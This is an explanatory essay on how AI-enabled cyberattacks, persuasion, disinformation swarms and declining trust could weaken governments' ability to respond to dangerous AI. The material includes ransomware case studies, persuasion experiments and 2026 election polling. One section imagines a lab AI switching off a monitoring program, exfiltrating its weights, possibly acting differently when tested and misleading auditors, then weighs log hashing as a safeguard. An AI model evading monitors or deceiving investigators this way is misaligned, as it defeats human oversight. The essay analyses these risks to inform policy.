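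Both reports come from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders can check few of the details. These attackers also took data, whereas the attack in Ireland shut down a health service. But the reports suggest that AI can replace much of the skilled labour that used to limit how many victims one criminal or spy could handle.

In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, reported that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. Success in a test does not guarantee success against an organization that monitors its network and responds to attacks. But the HSE barely monitored its network in 2021, and its defences were poor enough for well-known techniques to succeed. Its plan to improve them runs for seven years, during which the models will keep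 changing.

AI could therefore affect institutions mainly by making attacks more frequent. Services would then spend more time recovering, even if no attack were worse than the one on Ireland. More skilful attacks would also lengthen each recovery.

Defensive capacity also depends on decisions unrelated to AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks and essential services, lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. The White House also proposed cutting almost $500 million from the agency's budget of about $3 billion. The staff losses leave CISA with fewer people to respond to disruption from weaker AI. But neither AI nor a wave of attacks forced the losses or the proposed cut, so they are not evidence that such disruption reduces capacity.

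Headcount is a crude measure of capacity, and a smaller agency with better tools might do as much as a larger one. But some of an agency's work is hard to automate quickly, such as knowing whom to call at a water company and having that person's trust. Expertise also matters. In Ireland, PwC criticized both the number of security staff and their lack of the expertise their jobs required.

### The case that AI helps defenders more

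Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end. He begins his argument, in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, with the reasons software is insecure today.

Software has security flaws partly because companies earn money from new features, whereas a flaw costs the developer nothing until someone exploits it, and even then the losses often fall on other people. Barak's counterexample is TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program, which is nearly free of bugs because Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed errors since. If AI makes programming almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between features and fixes. AI might also eventually make formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification, practical for large and widely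 used software.

Security also requires a lot of tedious work, such as installing updates, checking settings and watching the network at night, which hospitals and city halls often cannot pay for. Barak thinks AI agents could give even a small organization a security team that works around the clock. People would still fall for fraudulent emails and AI systems for other tricks, but because they tend to make different mistakes, using both could be safer than relying on either alone.

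He also argues that if more computing power brings more intelligence, and law-abiding organizations have much more computing power than criminals, then defenders should be able to anticipate attacks and prepare for them, provided they use this advantage wisely.

The Irish case gives this argument considerable support. In the days before the attackers triggered the ransomware, a hospital had warned the HSE about suspicious activity, and the HSE's antivirus supplier had emailed its security team about threats that nobody had dealt with. The first infected workstation had gone more than a year without an antivirus update. Preventing these failures did not require exceptional skill, and an AI agent that read every alert and installed every update might well have stopped the attack.

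The same attackers also entered the networks of Ireland's Department of Health and Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, but monitoring services raised the alarm and both institutions prevented widespread encryption. The Comptroller and Auditor General reports that the department had put its monitoring contract out to tender at €61,000 for three years. If AI gave every public body protection at least that good, the claim that cyberattacks will wear down governments would be much weaker, and governments might be harder to disrupt than they were before AI.

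The argument is less convincing when the attacker is a misaligned AI system. Barak's point about resources assumes the bad actors have less computing power, but a system that turned against its developer could already be running on the developer's machines. He treats this danger separately and thinks current models do not secretly pursue long-term goals of their own, which would let developers use some models to monitor others. He does not rule out that more capable models will behave differently.

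Shared defences also have a drawback. Barak suggests that protecting many different systems may partly become a matter of protecting one common layer of AI. That would make updates much easier, but a flaw in the common layer would expose everyone who used it. The HSE's network had a similar weakness. It had few internal barriers, which made work easier for staff but also let the attackers move from one hospital to another.

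### The period when attackers lead

Barak concedes that AI may enable some new attacks in the short run, because attackers may adopt it earlier than defenders. That period might last months for a large software company, but it could easily last years for a public body with old equipment.

In 2021, more than a third of the HSE's servers ran software that its makers no longer fully supported. Many computers could not move to a newer version of Windows until the national medical imaging system had been upgraded. AI could help write that upgrade, but hospitals would still have to test and schedule it while continuing to scan patients. The HSE's chief executive told the state auditor in 2022 that replacing the older technology would take several years. A service can buy monitoring fairly quickly, and the HSE had substantially improved its monitoring by 2022. Governments that wanted to shorten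 the attackers' lead would get faster results from monitoring than from replacing every old machine.

The lead matters more the sooner dangerous AI arrives. If dangerous AI is 15 years away, most public bodies will have had time to catch up, and Barak's forecast would make cyberattacks a reason for optimism about institutions. If it is three years away, hospitals and ministries will probably still be exposed when it arrives. Faster AI progress does not remove the problem, because it gives defenders better tools but also brings dangerous systems closer.

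Before the danger from advanced AI is immediate, governments would also have to pass laws, agree on who may order a company to stop, and hire people who can test advanced models. These tasks fall in the years when attackers may be ahead of defenders, so they could compete with recovery from cyberattacks for the same specialists.

An attacker able to choose its moment might need to weaken a government for only a few days. Ireland's health service, the HSE, lost its email and networked telephones on the first morning of the disruption, and staff kept in touch by mobile phone, fax and face-to-face meetings. Managers set up a war room the next day, but a week passed before they had a full situation centre to run the recovery.

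## Disinformation and the ability to establish what happened

After a ransomware attack, officials know that their systems are down, but if someone claims that an AI system has escaped its developer's control, they may not know whether anything has happened. AI-generated falsehoods could keep them from finding out by persuading people of untrue claims, burying real warnings among false ones, or letting those responsible dismiss real evidence as fake.

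*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. By this definition, a country with widespread disinformation can still be epistemically secure, as long as its laboratories, courts and newspapers can find out what happened and tell people who will use their findings.

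In a later paper, *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, Seger (2023) argues that societies need increasing levels of epistemic security because of the risks they face. Her argument does not depend on present conditions being dire or on threats getting much worse. Dangerous AI might require faster agreement about more technical evidence than earlier crises did, so a society could fall short even if its information was as good as ever. That would be a reason to improve institutions, but it would not show that weaker AI had damaged them.

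### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

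Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The best strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point.

The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination, about 30% of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But when the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. The errors seem to be mostly a by-product of making so many claims, so an honest campaign could use the same methods without a large disadvantage.

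*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Some returned for a second study after coaching sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

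| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Whether listeners thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

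Most of AI's effect on opinions fades. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The models and participants differed, but together the results suggest that opinions mostly drift back within weeks and a small change persists. A campaign against a new AI law would therefore work best if it reached people shortly before the vote or kept talking to them.

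Reach is a bigger limitation. If 2% of a country's adults had a conversation that moved them by 14 points, average opinion would shift by less than 0.3 points, and by about 0.04 points after most of the effect had faded. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. A campaign aimed at the 20 members of a legislative committee would not need to reach so many people, but politicians hear competing advice and may be harder to move than survey participants.

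### The sceptics and the evidence from elections

In 2023, the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They thought more misinformation would make little difference, because demand limits its spread and most people see little of it. They thought better quality would make little difference either, since propagandists could already make convincing material. They also doubted that personalized messages would be much more persuasive than ordinary ones.

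When Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Studies of the 2024 elections were also reassuring. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections that year. About half involved no attempt to deceive, and people could have produced the deceptive content in the rest cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) studied the British, French and European elections and found no evidence that AI-made content had measurably changed the results.

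Newer experiments support the sceptics on personalization but weaken their argument about quality. A conversation with a chatbot is more persuasive than a written message, and in text conversations AI was also more persuasive than professional canvassers and elite debaters. As for demand, hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots each week, and some of them ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but these reports don't show that the technology has changed an election.

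Finding no effect on an election also doesn't rule out a small one, which might matter in a close race. Elections are also an imperfect guide to disputes about AI, because many voters have supported the same party for years, while few people have a settled opinion about what a particular AI system did. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over humans was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. This is only weak evidence about disputes over AI, because the issues were familiar British policy questions.

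Concern has partly moved from elections to emergencies. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports a CETaS warning that people increasingly use AI to spread disinformation and incite violence after terror attacks and similar incidents. A false story that lasts two days could ruin an evacuation, even if it may do little to an election two months away. Such a story would matter most to a response to dangerous AI if someone had to make a decision within those two days.

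### Swarms and buried warnings

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around the limit on reach. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

In the proposed mechanism, one operator runs thousands of these agents. The agents map a social network, then find and join communities that might be receptive. They post in each community's style and like one another's posts until members believe that most people around them agree. People take cues from their peers, so members change their opinions and repeat the message. Platforms catch simpler bots by looking for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but each agent in a swarm could write differently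 and post at different times.

Language models can already write credible propaganda, and they have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments. Deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images) appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has published duplicate articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. But Schroeder and colleagues give no example of an autonomous swarm that changed a population's opinions. They say the harms would depend partly on how platforms rank posts and make money.

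A swarm could delay a response without convincing anyone. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* lists information abundance among the threats to epistemic security, because it spreads people's attention thin and makes it harder for essential information to reach everyone who needs it. Suppose a regulator receives 20 reports of dangerous AI behaviour a week, two of them genuine, and has enough staff to check all 20. If a swarm adds 180 plausible fakes and the staff check 20 reports at random, each genuine report has a 10% chance of being checked.

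A filter would undo most of the harm. If software discarded 90% of the false reports and 10% of the genuine ones, about 22 reports would remain, and a genuine report would have about an 83% chance of reaching an investigator. This depends on how well the filter recognizes fakes made by people who know how it works. A regulator could also give laboratory employees a private channel that outsiders could not easily flood with false reports.

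### Dismissing true evidence

The liar's dividend depends on people knowing about fakes. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar’s Dividend* attributes the idea to law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who expected false denials to become more believable as the public learned more about deepfakes.

Easy forgery can make officials doubt genuine records even when they reason correctly. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's system has misbehaved, and then incriminating records appear. If the system had misbehaved, there was a 90% chance that such records would surface. If it had not, there was a 1% chance that somebody would forge them. The official should now be about 91% sure that the system misbehaved. If forgery becomes so easy that the 1% rises to 20%, the same records should leave the official only 33% sure, even if they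 are genuine.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) used five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test how much politicians gain from such denials. Participants learned about one of four real scandals from text or video. Some then read a response in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. Some responses stressed that nobody could know what was true, and others blamed the politician's opponents.

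The two kinds of denial increased support for the politician by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations after a text report. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed a politician who did not respond, compared with 32% to 34% for one who claimed the report was misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable towards the politician. These effects are modest, though large for a single short statement.

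Claiming that a video was fake mostly failed to raise support for the politician. Only one of four tests found a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents. That test took place in November 2022, almost two years after the first ones. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. This could explain the gain, since Chesney and Citron argue that such claims become more believable as people learn about deepfakes. But the test also came just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Convincing AI-generated video has become far easier to make since then, so the reassuring results for video may be out of date.

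The denials did not generally reduce trust in the media. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, 44% of people who saw no denial thought the politician had really made the offensive remark, compared with about 35% of those who saw one. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain from the denial.

Evidence about AI systems is more like the text reports than the videos. An AI system that acts against its instructions leaves behind computer records. Most people cannot read these records, and anyone could type fake ones. But the participants were members of the public judging from a short report, whereas a forensic specialist can examine the original files. False denials may therefore work better on voters than on investigators.

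### A dispute over a laboratory's logs

Suppose a laboratory is testing a new AI system that has been told not to contact outside computers. The laboratory's logs of the system's commands show it switching off a monitoring program and sending a large file to a server abroad. An employee gives a copy of the logs to the regulator, and parts of them appear online.

The company says the employee mistook a planned security exercise for a real event. A rival company says the file contained the system's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and calls on the government to close the laboratory. The foreign state where the server is located calls the logs a forgery meant to justify restrictions on its technology firms, and publishes a version in which a human employee sends the file.

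All three have a stake in what they say, but any of them could be right. The government would need answers to several questions, and no single body could answer them all.

| What someone has to establish | Who could check | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The logs are genuine and complete | Forensic specialists, with help from the firm that hosts the servers | The company controls most of the original records |
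| The system sent the file, rather than a person using its account | Security investigators and network operators | Part of the evidence is on the foreign server |
| The system had instructions not to send it | Investigators with access to the test plans and staff | The company could write a plan for an exercise afterwards |
| The system might do it again | Independent testers with access to the model | The system may behave differently during a test |
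| The danger justifies closing the laboratory or stopping the system | A regulator, ministers or a court | They depend on the earlier answers |

The company and the foreign state would cause the first delay by dismissing the incident. They can do this without proving their stories, because they only need to make the regulator unwilling to act until specialists have authenticated the logs. Their conflicting stories also give the specialists different possibilities to check. The logs may be forged, in which case there may be no incident to investigate, or they may be genuine records of a harmless exercise.

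A flood of fakes would then slow the investigators. Once the leaked extracts are public, anyone can produce altered copies with different files, dates or instructions. The specialists can ignore most of these if they have the originals, but journalists and legislators probably can't. A second employee with real evidence might write to the regulator in the same week as a thousand fake employees. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that people may falsely accuse real users of being bots, which would be an easy way to discredit that second employee.

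Persuasion would matter most when institutions decide whether to act. A regulator that already has the power to stop the system might not need the public to agree, but if closing the laboratory requires a new law, the company has months to try to persuade voters and legislators. It may also be able to influence them through its own chatbot, which millions of people might ask about what happened at the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that supply persuasive AI could decide which positions their models argue for.

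The system could also try to influence the outcome. Investigators would probably ask it why it sent the file, and a capable system could give a long, well-supported and misleading answer. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that misaligned systems might persuade their auditors, but their experiments did not test it. The participants were ordinary people discussing public policy, whereas professional auditors could refuse to accept the system's claims without separate evidence.

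Waiting for certainty before making a statement can leave room for false stories. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) gives the example of Southport, an English town where official reporting of a violent attack in 2024 was delayed. Invented stories about the attacker's identity filled the gap and fuelled riots. In the dispute over the logs, a regulator that said nothing for a month would leave the public with only the three rival accounts. It could instead publish what it had confirmed and list what it was still checking, much as Gomez and Shandler advise after a cyberattack. However, an early statement could turn out to be wrong, which would give the company a true example of official error to cite.

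Acting on false evidence would also be costly. If the foreign state were right and the rival had forged the logs, closing the laboratory would punish an innocent company, and officials might be slower to believe the next report. The four-step model of a response leaves this out, because it counts only failures to respond to real dangers. (Governments have already faced real disputes of this kind, with less at stake than in this example.)

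### Shortening the investigation

Provenance tools record where a piece of data came from and whether anyone has changed it. The basic method for logs is old and fairly simple. The computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from each new entry and the hash of the entry before it. Changing any entry therefore changes its hash and every later one. If the laboratory sends the latest hash to an outside body every hour, it cannot secretly change earlier entries, because the altered log would no longer match the hashes already sent. The outside body receives only the hashes, so the laboratory's secrets stay private.

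In the example, the regulator could compare the leaked copy with the hashes and reject the foreign state's or the employee's version within hours. If the laboratory had to register its test plans in the same way, the company could not invent an exercise afterwards. When provenance makes forgery harder, it also increases the official's confidence. In the earlier calculation, that confidence rose from 33% to 91% when the chance of a successful forgery fell from 20% to 1%.

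Hashes cannot show that an entry was true when the computer recorded it, or that the computer recorded everything. A system that can switch off a monitoring program might also be able to stop the logging or write false entries. The laboratory would have to keep the logs on a machine that the system could not alter, and let outsiders verify this. Schroeder and colleagues are similarly cautious about proving that online accounts belong to real people. They think stronger provenance is one of the most promising ways to make manipulation harder, but note that attackers can hijack verified accounts and that whistleblowers may need anonymity.

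AI can also help check claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model that could search the web to assess the 466,769 claims in the 2025 persuasion experiments, too many for professional fact-checkers to read in a reasonable time. On a sample of claims, the model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The same kind of tool could answer many false public statements about the laboratory within minutes.

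It would be less useful for establishing what happened inside the laboratory, the central question, because the web holds no reliable account of that. Investigators would need AI to search millions of log entries for the few that mattered, and people to confirm what it found. They would also be unwise to rely on the laboratory's own model. People may trust such tools too readily. One speaker in *AI and the Future of Knowledge*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's account of a public discussion, described users placing undue trust in AI to confirm whether information is valid.

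Faster fact-checking alone may not produce a fast decision. Suppose, using invented durations, that without these tools it takes 14 days to authenticate the logs, 14 to work out who sent the file, 21 to test the system and 7 to advise ministers, for a total of 56 days. If registered hashes cut the first step to one day and AI cuts the second to five, the total falls to 34. Testing then takes up most of that time, and neither tool shortens it. Independent testers who already had access to the model and knew how to run it might finish in 10 days instead of 21, bringing the total to 23.

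Even a fast and accurate investigation would not convince people who distrust the government that ran it, and the foreign state could reject its findings whatever the hashes showed. Schroeder and colleagues suggest an impartial international body that would investigate severe cross-border influence operations and publish verified reports. A similar body for AI incidents could ask the foreign state for the server's records and would be less likely to be suspected of taking sides. Governments would have to set it up before an incident, because negotiating its membership and powers would probably take much longer than 56 days.

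## Distrust, polarization and compliance with government measures

Distrust is likely to do the most damage to measures that need the public's cooperation. A government can order a company to switch off an AI system even if half the country rejects the findings behind the order, whereas a vaccination campaign depends on people choosing to come. Covid-19 tested measures that rely on public cooperation in almost every country.

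### Trust and Covid-19

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. Official counts miss many infections, so the researchers estimated the true number from deaths, hospital records, reported cases and antibody surveys. They adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions governments cannot quickly change, such as altitude, season and national income. They tested 28 characteristics, one at a time, to see which were associated with fewer infections or a lower death rate among the infected.

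The two leading scores of pandemic preparedness, the Global Health Security Index and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, had no meaningful association with either outcome, and neither did measures of health-care capacity or ratings of government effectiveness. Countries had fewer infections if they had less corruption, more trust in government and, above all, more trust between people, measured by how many agreed that most people can be trusted.

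If these associations are causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections (plausible range 6% to 18%). Doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40% (24% to 51%). Denmark is only at about the 75th percentile, so it is not an extreme benchmark.

Bollyky and colleagues warn that comparing whole countries cannot show what caused the differences between them. Low trust between people often accompanies income inequality and corruption, and the researchers tested each characteristic separately, so some of the 40% may be due to inequality or corruption instead. Some of the trust surveys also date from the pandemic, so governments that handled it well may have earned trust by doing so. Trust also had no clear association with the share of infected people who died.

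It is also unclear how trust would have reduced infections. More trusting countries vaccinated more of their people, at least among the richer countries that had enough vaccine. But trust was already associated with fewer infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were widely available. Reduced travel may not explain that early association, because Bollyky and colleagues report a link between reduced movement and corruption, but not with trust. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?*, studied deaths in mainly advanced countries and also found better outcomes where people trusted their government and one another. Antipathy to vaccines played no role in his models. He found little sign that authoritarian governments did better than high-trust societies, so coercion does not seem to have been a good substitute for trust.

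Within the United States, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* links higher average social trust to lower Covid-19 mortality. Its trust data come from surveys taken between 2002 and 2018, so the pandemic cannot have influenced the answers. The paper suggests that income inequality combined with non-compliance with health measures could explain the result, but it did not measure this.

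### Party and compliance

American compliance also differed by party. Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020) used smartphone location data and found that people in counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2016 reduced their movements less in spring 2020 than people in counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) matched deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations. Republicans had more excess deaths than Democrats, and most of the gap opened after every adult could get a vaccine. The data did not include individuals' vaccination status, so the researchers could not confirm that vaccination explained the gap.

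General distrust of the government does not explain this pattern well, because a Republican was president in 2020. People seem to have paid more attention to which politicians and officials supported a measure. In an emergency caused by AI, half of the country could therefore comply well with government measures while the other half complied poorly, even if average trust had not changed.

A modest gap in compliance can make a measure fail. Suppose each infected person passes a disease to 2.5 others, and people who follow the rules infect 75% fewer. If 85% of people follow the rules, the average falls to about 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks. If only 70% do, the average is about 1.2 and the epidemic grows. Starting from 1,000 new infections, the tenth round of transmission would produce about 370 infections at 85% compliance and about 5,600 at 70%.

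But trust can recover during an emergency. Bollyky and colleagues write that rebuilding public trust helped end the Ebola epidemic in west Africa, where Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and identify infected people. If local messengers can restore enough trust within months, distrust is less of a handicap than a shortage of trained specialists, who may take years to replace.

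### Whether trust is collapsing

In The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world*, political scientists describe their analysis of 3,377 surveys taken in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. They separated trust in representative institutions, such as parliaments, from trust in institutions that implement policy, such as the police and the civil service.

Across the world's democracies, the share of people who trusted parliament fell by about 8 percentage points between 1990 and 2019, and the share who trusted the government by about 7. Trust in the police rose by more than 12 points and trust in the civil service by about 5. Trust in the legal system had no clear overall trend, although it seems to have fallen recently in the United States. A different statistical method puts the fall in trust in parliament at 18 points, so the size of the decline is uncertain,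 but every method the researchers tried showed a decline.

Trust in parliament showed no clear trend in most countries. It fell in about 36 democracies, including the United States, France and Brazil, and rose in only six: Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. So people in many democracies have become more suspicious of the politicians who decide on a response, but generally not of the officials who carry it out.

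AI can explain little of this, because the surveys end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The algorithms that select social media posts are older and may have contributed, but trust in the police rose over the same period, which would be odd if the algorithms had made people generally distrustful. The 2008 financial crisis is a more likely cause of part of the decline, since trust in parliament fell sharply around then in several countries.

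Nobody seems to have measured how much AI has changed trust in institutions since 2019. The experiments on cyberattacks show that an attack can lower confidence in government, and the research on robots found that the people most exposed to them were less satisfied with democracy. Neither kind of study can show how much of a national trend is due to AI. To measure that, researchers would need surveys of trust from before and after AI adoption, in places that adopted it at different times for reasons unrelated to their politics. Weaker AI may also damage trust between people more than trust in government, for example if fraudsters use it to imitate relatives' voices. That would be the more worrying effect if the Covid-19 estimates are right, but it has not been measured either.

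### Public opinion on AI by party

A law on AI would be easier to pass if voters in both parties wanted it. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favoured strict regulation. Party had no significant effect after controlling for ideology, age, education and other characteristics, but this is only limited evidence of agreement, because controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. Politicians also agreed across party lines. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill, and 17 Republican governors had already opposed the moratorium.

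A University of Maryland survey that summer asked about particular powers and found Republicans at least as supportive as Democrats (RCR Wireless, *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation*, 2025). More recent polls have mostly asked how people feel about AI, and these show wider partisan gaps. They include an AP-NORC poll (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), and a survey on data centres (The Conversation, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026).

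| Opinion | Date | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI strictly | April 2025 | 66 | 54 | Eichen and colleagues |
| The government should certify AI models | Summer 2025 | 81 | 84 | RCR Wireless |
| The government should audit AI already in use | Summer 2025 | 78 | 82 | RCR Wireless |
| Opposed to a data centre in their community | August 2026 | 76 | 52 | The Conversation |
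| AI is developing too fast | October 2026 | About 75 | About 50 | Los Angeles Times |
| AI is bad for society | October 2026 | 63 | 47 | The Pulse of NH |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | October 2026 | 40 | 24 | The Pulse of NH |

The parties may be moving apart, or they may disagree more about how harmful AI is than about what the government should do. Polls on catastrophe give some reason to think they are moving apart. In July 2023, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), three in four voters in each party thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In April 2025, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told Eichen and colleagues that AI would threaten the future of humanity. By October 2026, the gap between the parties on extinction was 16 points. The three polls worded the question differently, so this is not a reliable trend.

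Voters still mostly agree across party lines about controlling AI. About eight in ten American adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Party leaders are further apart than their voters. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing its development, while many Democrats made opposition to the industry part of their 2026 campaigns. The agreement among voters might not last if Republicans took their cues from Trump, as many seem to have done over Covid-19.

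Public support for regulating AI could also weaken when people hear opposing arguments. In the Maryland survey, 59% to 69% agreed with arguments against stifling innovation, and 77% to 84% agreed that preventing harm was better than reacting to it, so at least a third of respondents must have accepted both. Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with China, so a campaign against a particular bill would probably emphasize that competition.

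### Campaign money

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules, which would apply to AI companies including Anthropic. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee had raised by the autumn.

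According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, as did at least 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future. These results are weak evidence of which side persuaded voters, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI.

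The two networks opposed each other directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the victory cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation from Brockman, who withdrew after OpenAI's employees objected. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

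Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But a group needs fewer politicians on its side to block a law than to pass one. Most federal laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, so opponents can block a bill at any of these stages.

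### AI in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress mainly because of the cost of living and disapproval of Trump, according to *CBS News exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). AI mattered less, and chiefly through data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor.

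Voters who opposed data centres favoured Democrats. In the August survey, 48% of opponents planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still mostly voted Republican. After public opinion turned against data centres, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said the state would stop issuing permits for them, but he still lost the election.

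Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict data centres or related construction. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the 40 were in Ohio and that some only added zoning rules or required approval. Cato, a libertarian think tank, is sceptical of such restrictions, but the caution is fair. The reasons people gave in the August survey also suggest that the votes were mostly about local nuisances. Of the answers, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers.

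Banning a data centre in one county does little to control dangerous AI, because the company can build somewhere else. It might even distract legislators, if they come to believe that limiting data centres is what voters mean by regulating AI. But some of the winners have broader plans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey promising technology executives a flood of subpoenas. Subpoenas could be useful even without a new law, since they can force a company to hand over evidence about its systems.

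### Many people or a few companies

Only a few companies can currently build the most advanced AI, so a government could restrict its development without changing how most people behave. The restriction would require legislators to pass a law, courts to uphold it, officials to inspect the companies, and the companies to obey. Other responses to dangerous AI would need far more people to cooperate.

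| Measure | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Stopping a company from training a dangerous system | The company, inspectors and the courts |
| Restricting the sale of AI chips | Manufacturers, customs officials and other governments |
| Switching off a popular AI service | The provider, and customers willing to live without it |
| Withdrawing a model that people have downloaded | Everyone who has a copy |
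| Containing a pathogen that someone designed with AI | Most of the population |
| Preventing a run on banks during a large cyberattack | Most depositors |

The measures at the top of the table depend less on public trust, but each refusal to comply matters more. An epidemic can shrink even if 15% of people ignore the rules, but a ban on training a dangerous system may fail completely if one of five developers ignores it. Governments can compensate by monitoring five companies closely, which they cannot do with a hundred million households.

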